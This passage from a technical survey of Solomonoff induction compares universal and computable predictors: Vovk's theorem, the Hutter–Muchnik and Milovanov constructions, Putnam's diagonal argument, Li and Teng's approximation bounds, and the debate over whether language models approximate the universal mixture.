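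The proof that the sequence isn't random relies on Vovk's 1987 theorem. The previous section used half of this theorem, which says that the forecasts of two computable measures converge to each other on any sequence that is random for both. Huttegger and colleagues state the full version for measures that give every string positive probability. If a sequence is random for one of the measures, it is random for the other exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their forecasts along the sequence have a finite sum. For the drifting source and the fair coin, the squared distances shrink only like 1/t, so their sum is infinite and no sequence is random for both.

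Vovk's theorem also explains an earlier example, in which a rival to the fair coin gave a 1 the probability 1/2 + 1/(t + 2). The squared distances shrink like 1/t², so their sum is finite, and by the theorem the two sources have the same random sequences. This is why no amount of data could decisively favour one of them.

M therefore converges on some non-random sequences and fails to converge on some random ones. Lattimore and Hutter think the set of sequences on which M converges is unlikely to have an elegant description, and Huttegger and colleagues write that nobody has yet identified it precisely in terms of algorithmic randomness.

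### A mixture without persistent defects

Hutter and Muchnik constructed two predictors, D and W, that converge on every random sequence for every computable source. D mixes all computable measures and leaves out the defective programs that M includes. If μ is number k on the list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, its weight in D is k^(-6) · 2^(-k), which is much smaller than its weight in M when k is large.

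The proof depends on these small weights. Let D_k be the part of D that comes from the first k programs. One bit per program records whether it computes a measure, so D_k is computable given those k bits, even though no general method can find them. The obvious proof works for computable predictors, so D_k converges on every μ-random sequence once k is large enough to include μ.

Next we add the remaining measures one at a time. Adding the k-th measure changes the forecasts by a total squared Hellinger distance whose average is proportional to that measure's weight. On a single random sequence, the change can exceed this average by a factor of about k² · 2^k, mostly because describing D_k takes k extra bits. Multiplying this factor by the weight cancels the 2^k and leaves k^(-4). Combining the steps contributes another factor of k², which leaves k^(-2), so the changes have a finite sum.

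D is of little use as a predictor, since Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that no algorithm can approximate it even at an unknown rate. W fixes this by readmitting some defective programs. A program's semimeasure stays in W at length n only if its probabilities for the strings of that length demonstrably add up to more than 1 − 1/n. A true measure passes at every length. Any other semimeasure fails at some length, and W treats its probability as 0 from that length on. For instance, a semimeasure whose probabilities add up to 0.8 at every length would drop out after four bits.

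An algorithm can carry out this check, so W is lower semicomputable. Each defective program affects the forecasts for only finitely many steps, and along a random sequence the ratio of W to D tends to 1. W's forecasts therefore approach D's, which approach μ's.

Since D and W dominate every computable measure, Solomonoff's theorem and the cap on regret against any computable predictor both apply to them. But they don't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence on which D's probability for the first n bits is at most about n · 2^(-√n) times M's. For the first 10,000 bits, M's probability is at least 10^26 times D's, ignoring constants. The sequence is not random for any computable measure, so the difference doesn't matter when the source is computable, but it may matter otherwise. The proofs that normalised M learns simple patterns in arbitrary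 data rely on its dominating semimeasures that D and W need not dominate.

### Choosing the best explanation

Milovanov drops the mixture altogether and forecasts with one computable measure at a time. After a history x, the predictor uses the measure Q with the smallest value of

3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x).

The second term is the length of the data when compressed with Q's forecasts. Suppose a fair coin has a 10-bit program and a coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4 has a 20-bit program. The biased coin starts 30 bits behind. If three quarters of the tosses are 1s, it saves about 0.19 bits per toss, so it becomes the better explanation after about 160 tosses.

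This method converges on every random sequence, and the proof compares each measure's score with −log₂ M(x). On a sequence that is random for μ, the score of μ stays within a constant of −log₂ M(x). By dominance, the score of any other measure Q is at least −log₂ M(x) + 2K(Q), up to a constant, so only finitely many measures are simple enough ever to have the lowest score. If the sequence is not random for one of these measures, that measure's score rises without limit relative to μ's, and the predictor eventually stops using it. The sequence is random for the rest, and by Vovk's theorem their forecasts converge to μ's, so the predictor's forecasts converge even if it switches between these measures forever.

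Milovanov proves that the total squared error is finite on every random sequence and that its expected value is at most of order K(μ) · 2^(1.5K(μ)). For a 10-bit source, this bound is about 330,000, ignoring the constant factor, compared with about 3.5 for M. The exponential factor comes from counting how many measures might serve as the best explanation at some time. Milovanov knows of no sequence on which that many do, and hopes for a polynomial bound.

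The method has another weakness that doesn't show up in squared error. On any natural reference machine, "every bit is 0" soon becomes the best explanation of a run of zeros, and the predictor then assigns probability 0 to a 1. If a 1 then appears, the log loss is infinite. M, D and W never assign probability 0 to a possible bit.

The table compares the predictors. K is K(μ), k is the position of μ on the list of semimeasures, and d is the base-2 logarithm of the largest value that M(x)/μ(x) reaches along the sequence. "Order" means up to a constant factor.

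| Predictor | What it dominates | How computable it is | Bound on expected total squared error | Total squared error on one random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture M | Every lower semicomputable semimeasure | Lower semicomputable | ½ K ln 2 | Infinite on some sequences |
| Hutter and Muchnik's D | Every computable measure | Not computable, and probably not approximable at any rate | ½ (k ln 2 + 6 ln k) | Order k⁷ · 2^(k+d) |
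| Hutter and Muchnik's W | Every computable measure | Lower semicomputable | ½ (k ln 2 + 6 ln k) | Errors tend to 0, with no known bound on the total |
| Milovanov's best explanation | Not every computable measure, on natural machines | Not computable | Order K · 2^(1.5K) | Order (K + d) · 2^((3K+d)/2) |

The position k can be exponential in K, which makes D's bound for a single sequence doubly exponential. For a source at position 1,000, a number with only ten binary digits, that bound is of order 10^322, while D's bound on the expected total error is 367. These are upper limits from particular proofs, and the actual errors may be far smaller. Still, nobody has shown that a predictor can converge on every random sequence and also have a bound on its expected error as good as M's.

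### What goes wrong in M

Huttegger and colleagues prove a theorem that nearly covers M. In it, μ is a computable source, and ρ is any computable measure whose expected regret against μ stays bounded. Both measures give every string positive probability. The theorem is that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if and only if, for every such ρ, the one-step KL divergences of ρ from μ have a finite sum along the sequence.

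The obvious proof works for one direction of the theorem because ρ is computable. The other direction is new. For every sequence that is not random, some computable ρ with bounded expected regret has divergences from μ that sum to infinity along that sequence. Randomness can therefore also be defined as agreement with all sufficiently close computable forecasters. The theorem also holds for forecasts of any fixed number of coming bits. If the bound on expected regret must also be computable, the theorem characterises Schnorr randomness instead, a weaker notion whose tests have computable probabilities.

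Fujiwara had noted that Vovk's theorem becomes false if KL divergence replaces squared Hellinger distance. The new characterisation is consistent with this because it involves all suitable rivals of μ together, whereas Vovk's theorem compares two particular measures on one sequence.

M's expected regret against μ is at most K(μ) ln 2, so M meets every condition on ρ except that it is neither computable nor a measure. If it were a computable measure, it would converge on every random sequence, so weak dominance or large regret can't explain its failure. Incomputability alone can't explain it either, because D is harder to compute than M and still converges. Lower semicomputability alone can't explain it, because W is also lower semicomputable and converges.

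W and M differ in how long defective programs last. Each one drops out of W after finitely many bits, but in M, κ keeps its full weight forever, even though it leaks probability at every 0 in α, because it gives the sequence exactly as much probability as M does. Semimeasures like κ and ν can track α because an algorithm can approach α from one side. Levin included defective programs in the mixture so that an algorithm could approximate it. An algorithm can also approximate W, even though each defective program affects W for only a limited time.

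### Universal semimeasures that are not mixtures

Both of Lattimore and Hutter's proofs rely on M being a weighted sum. If M contains κ as a component, the rest of M is also a semimeasure, so it can't compensate for κ's leak. A universal semimeasure that merely dominates κ need not split this way. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether such a semimeasure could converge on every random sequence.

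Some universal semimeasures are not universal mixtures. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that every universal mixture must leak at every step. After a string of length n, the leak is at least a fraction c · 2^(-K(n)) of the string's probability, for some constant c > 0, because a short program can run any other program and stop its output after n bits. They then changed a universal semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The result doesn't leak at the first step, so it is not a universal mixture, but it still dominates everything the original does.

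This example doesn't help with convergence, however. From the third bit onwards, it makes the same forecasts as the semimeasure it came from, so if that semimeasure was a mixture, the example fails to converge on the same α. Lattimore and Hutter ask for an example that is not "essentially" a mixture.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses the existence result of Wood and colleagues to distinguish different kinds of universal machine. Young also proves that any weighted sum over a list that includes every universal mixture is itself a universal mixture, provided that all the weights are positive and an algorithm can approximate them from below. This theorem doesn't address convergence, but combined with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, it implies that averaging over all reference machines would not produce a predictor that converges on every random sequence.

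Hutter and Muchnik expect that any universal semimeasure that converges on all of them would have "particularly interesting additional structure". It would also be fragile. Their second proof shows that mixing in an arbitrarily small share of the semimeasure q, even one part in a million, would make it fail on its own α.

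## Does a predictor that can be computed keep the guarantee?

No algorithm can compute the forecasts of any of the four predictors in the last table. No computable predictor can converge for every computable source, so a predictor that runs on a real computer can keep Solomonoff's guarantee only for a narrower class of sources.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns probability at most 1/2. The predictor's total squared error on this sequence grows without limit.

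For Laplace's rule, with ties going to 0, the sequence is 010101…. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The rule never learns the alternation. We could mix in the hypothesis that the bits alternate, but the new predictor would also be computable, so it would fail on some other computable sequence.

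An algorithm that can only approximate a forecast may never determine whether the forecast is above or below 1/2. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) avoids this problem by approximating each forecast to within 1/6, which still guarantees an error of at least 1/3 at every step.

If the predictor has a k-bit program, the sequence that defeats it has a program only a constant number of bits longer. M's errors on that sequence therefore add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

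### Why semimeasures are only a partial escape

Sterkenburg compares the move to semimeasures with a standard step in computability theory. Suppose an algorithm could list all the programs that give an answer for every input. We could then write a program that, on input i, runs the i-th program on i and adds 1 to the answer. This program always answers, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every program there. The contradiction disappears if the list can include programs that run forever, because the i-th program may then have no answer to add 1 to. Similarly, the lower semicomputable semimeasures include universal ones, although no computable measure dominates all the others.

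An algorithm can approximate from below the probabilities M gives to whole strings, but not its forecasts. If it could approximate every forecast this way, we could write 1s until the approximations showed that M's forecast for another 1 was above 1/2. They would eventually show this, because M learns an endless run of 1s. We would then write a 0 and go back to writing 1s, repeating the process forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M should learn it, but M would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

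Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call forecasts like M's *limit computable*, because an algorithm's estimates converge to them, though at an unknown rate. But if the programs that eventually hang are removed, then for some reference machines no algorithm can approximate what remains, even in the limit.

Anyone who uses such estimates has to stop at some point and make a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, people couldn't follow the method.

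### Competing with a smaller class

A mixture can be computable if an algorithm can list its members and every member always gives an answer. Leshem uses the primitive-recursive forecasters, whose programs may contain a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Such a program always halts, though it may take a very long time. This large class includes Laplace's rule and every forecaster with a fixed finite memory.

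Leshem's "superpredictor" averages these forecasters and gives less weight to those with higher losses. The loss at each step is the probability assigned to the wrong bit. To keep each step finite, forecaster number e joins only after e(e + 1)/2 bits. On every sequence, the superpredictor's total loss over N bits exceeds that of forecaster e by at most

e(e + 1)/2 + √N · (ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43).

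For forecaster number 1,000 and a billion bits, this is about 951,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of the number of bits. The average excess loss tends to 0, and the guarantee needs no assumption about the source.

The superpredictor is computable but not primitive recursive. If it were primitive recursive, Putnam's construction would give a primitive-recursive sequence that defeats it. But one of the listed forecasters would predict that sequence perfectly, so the superpredictor would learn to predict it too, which is a contradiction. Some computable sequences that are not primitive recursive still defeat the superpredictor.

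The guarantee is weaker than M's in three ways. First, the excess loss can grow like √N, which is unavoidable for this kind of loss. Second, a forecaster with a 100-bit program might be around number 2^100 on the list, and would then join only after about 2^199 bits. Third, a low loss does not require accurate probabilities. If a coin lands 1 with probability 3/4, always predicting 1 with certainty has an expected loss of 1/4 per toss, while the correct forecast of 3/4 has an expected loss of 3/8.

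For guessing, however, the result covers much more than the listed forecasters. Leshem considers computable sources that are stationary and ergodic, meaning that their statistics stay the same over time and can be learned from one long run. On every Martin-Löf random sequence from such a source, the superpredictor's average loss tends to the lowest possible value.

A computable predictor can also keep Solomonoff's own bound for the sources on the list. An ordinary Bayesian mixture that gives forecaster e the weight 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)) is computable, and it dominates each forecaster's measure. If forecaster 1,000 gives the true probabilities, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most ½ ln(1,001 · 1,002), or about 6.9. The same approach works for larger classes, such as the predictors that a fixed system of arithmetic can prove always give an answer. By Putnam's argument, no such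 class contains every computable predictor.

### When a predictor is only close to the mixture

Practical learning methods don't calculate a mixture exactly. Li and Teng study what happens to Solomonoff's bound when a predictor ρ only approximates a mixture ξ of computable measures. To measure closeness, they draw a source according to its weight in ξ and then draw data from that source. They assume that ρ's expected total log loss on such data, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most η bits higher than ξ's.

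Under this assumption, ρ's expected total squared error stays finite for every source in the mixture. For a source of weight w, it is at most about

0.55 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

compared with 0.35 · log₂(1/w) for ξ itself. The extra term η/w can be enormous. Suppose η is 0.001 bits. For a source of weight 2^(-10), the bound is about 6.0, compared with 3.5 for the exact mixture. For a weight of 2^(-20) it is about 586, compared with 6.9, and for a weight of 2^(-100) it is about 7 · 10^26, compared with 34.7. The totals of squared Hellinger distance and KL divergence also stay finite, with bounds of the same order.

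The following construction shows why the extra term can be so large. Suppose the source always prints one particular sequence, and ξ gives the opening of that sequence a probability of one in a million. Let ρ make the same forecasts as ξ, except that after this opening it forecasts 1/2 for each of the next 1,000 bits of the sequence. Data drawn from ξ begin this way only once in a million draws, and in those draws each altered forecast adds at most one bit to the gap on average, so the total gap is at most 0.001 bits. But the source always prints this opening, so the altered forecasts contribute 250 to ρ's total squared error. Li and Teng use this construction to prove that, for infinitely many sources, no bound of a smaller order than η/w is possible.

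The excess squared error, averaged over sources according to their weights, is at most 0.35η, or 0.00035 in the example. A predictor can therefore do almost as well as the mixture on average and still fail badly on a rare source. The average result also holds for KL divergence, but not for Hellinger distance.

If no source is more than C times as likely in testing as in training, the average excess error is at most of order log C + Cη. For two reference machines whose program lengths never differ by more than c bits, C can be as large as 4^c, about a million when c is 10. Changing the machine adds only a multiple of c to the exact mixture's bound, but for an approximate predictor it can also multiply the η term by 4^c.

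No computable predictor can satisfy the assumption for the universal mixture over an infinite sequence. If one did, its total error would be finite for every computable source, including the one that prints the predictor's own adversarial sequence, but its total error on that sequence is infinite. Li and Teng's inequalities also imply that if the adversarial sequence has weight w in the mixture, the gap over the first n bits is at least w · (0.63n − log₂(1/w)). For w = 2^(-20), this bound is about 0.6 bits after a million bits and grows linearly with n. For w = 2^(-100), the bound doesn't reach one bit until n is about 2 · 10^30.

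The gap can therefore be small at a fixed length, which is the case that matters for training. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained on sequences of length n drawn from the mixture. The part of its average excess squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The expected log-loss gap can still be infinite, because a trained predictor may give probability 0 to something it never saw. These results cover only test sequences as long as the training sequences, and Li and Teng leave longer ones open.

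### Do language models approximate M?

A large language model is trained to minimise log loss when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that this training approximates M.

Wan and Mei associate each text x with a family of programs. Each program contains a compressed copy of x, which the language model decompresses, and a random seed from which the model continues the text. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed copy. Adding up 2^(-length) over these programs gives M̄(x), which is at most M(x) because the sum for M(x) also includes all the other programs that print x. Lower training loss raises M̄(x), and they conclude that M̄(x) approaches M(x). They then apply Solomonoff's bound to language models to explain, among other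 things, how a model learns from examples in its prompt.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity can rise without getting close to its upper limit. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, and note that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that M̄ is close to M. That assumption is false on the model's own adversarial sequence. The model gives the first n tokens a probability of at most 2^(-n), so M̄ shrinks at least that fast, while M stays above a positive constant.

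M̄ can fall further below M with each token, even when the model predicts every token perfectly. Wan and Mei estimate that each token adds about two bits to the compressed text, which shrinks M̄ by a factor of about four. They point out that this factor cancels when the forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1. But the rescaled forecasts are just the model's own, so M̄ gives no independent reason to think they are close to M's.

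Wan and Mei also tested their theory's prediction that a model learns more from hard prompt examples, meaning those whose correct labels it assigns low probability. Hard examples led to higher accuracy than easy ones in all 12 combinations of four models and three text-classification tasks, with gains of 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This is evidence for the selection method, but hard examples could be more informative for many reasons unrelated to M.

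Sterkenburg has a more general objection to describing practical methods as approximations of Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within chosen limits on program length and running time. The predictor then counts as an approximation of M on that machine, so the description rules out no computable predictor. Sterkenburg's example is research on neural networks' bias towards simple functions. Wan and Mei's argument contains a similar step. They build the trained model's weights into the reference machine, so the weights don't count towards the length of any program. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, that leaves out 128 billion bits.

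The objection has less force against a claim that fixes the machine in advance and states a number, as Li and Teng do with η, because such a claim can be false. Sterkenburg's other point is that any approximation that can run loses M's guarantee of converging for every computable source. Sterkenburg recommends studying which kinds of data a learning method suits.

### Evidence from trained models

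Zenil and colleagues point out that log loss rewards a model for matching its training data but does not weight programs by length. A model could still learn to imitate a mixture if its training data came from one. Young describes an experiment in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the output of programs for a universal machine. Transformers, the design behind most language models, predicted this output best, but they did worse on sequences of lengths that were not in the training data. Later work attributed this to how the networks encoded each symbol's position.

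Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a known class of programs. They compared each model's log loss with that of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which predicts using only the frequencies of the symbols so far. A mixture that gives this rule 10 per cent of the weight can have a log loss at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, higher than the rule's. After 24 symbols, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits higher than the rule's, and the median model's was 36.5 bits higher.

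Missing that limit is only weak evidence that a model doesn't behave like a mixture that includes the rule, because the 10 per cent weight is arbitrary. A mixture that gives the rule a weight of 2^(-13) can trail it by up to 13 bits, and a universal mixture can trail it by up to the length of the rule's program. Whether the deficit stops growing matters more. Over 256 symbols, the three best models' deficits levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as they would for a mixture with a smaller weight on the rule. Other models' deficits kept growing, which is better evidence that those models don't behave like such a mixture.

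### What a proof would need to establish

Solomonoff's bound carries over to a trained model and a particular source only if the model's expected regret against that source stays below a fixed limit, however long the data run. Dominance is one way to ensure this. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor has such a limit for every computable source, so a claim that the bound holds for a real model has to specify a class of sources, and perhaps a maximum data length.

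A model with fixed weights that reads only a fixed number of recent symbols can lose the guarantee even when the class contains only two sources. Suppose it reads the last ten tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. Both coins produce runs of ten 1s infinitely often, and the model makes the same forecast after every such run. That forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 for one of the coins, so the total squared error for that coin is infinite. The exact mixture avoids this because it uses the whole history.

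At a fixed length, a small average gap would be enough only if it were small compared with the weight of the source. For a source of weight 2^(-100), η/w stays below 100 only if η is less than about 8 · 10^(-29) bits. No experiment could measure average log loss that precisely, so the bound would need a mathematical proof or a much smaller class of sources.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a reference for such a small class. The reference covers every program up to a fixed length in a language with five instructions. A program of three instructions counts as 11 bits, so it gets a weight of 2^(-11). Because the list of programs is finite, an algorithm can calculate the exact Bayesian predictions and compare a language model's answers with them. This comparison can reveal errors on the cases it includes,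 but a bound must hold for every history of the chosen length.

Nobody in this debate has proved such a bound for a trained language model. Wan and Mei apply the theorem about M without showing that it holds for such a model, and Li and Teng derive their bounds from an assumed value of η.
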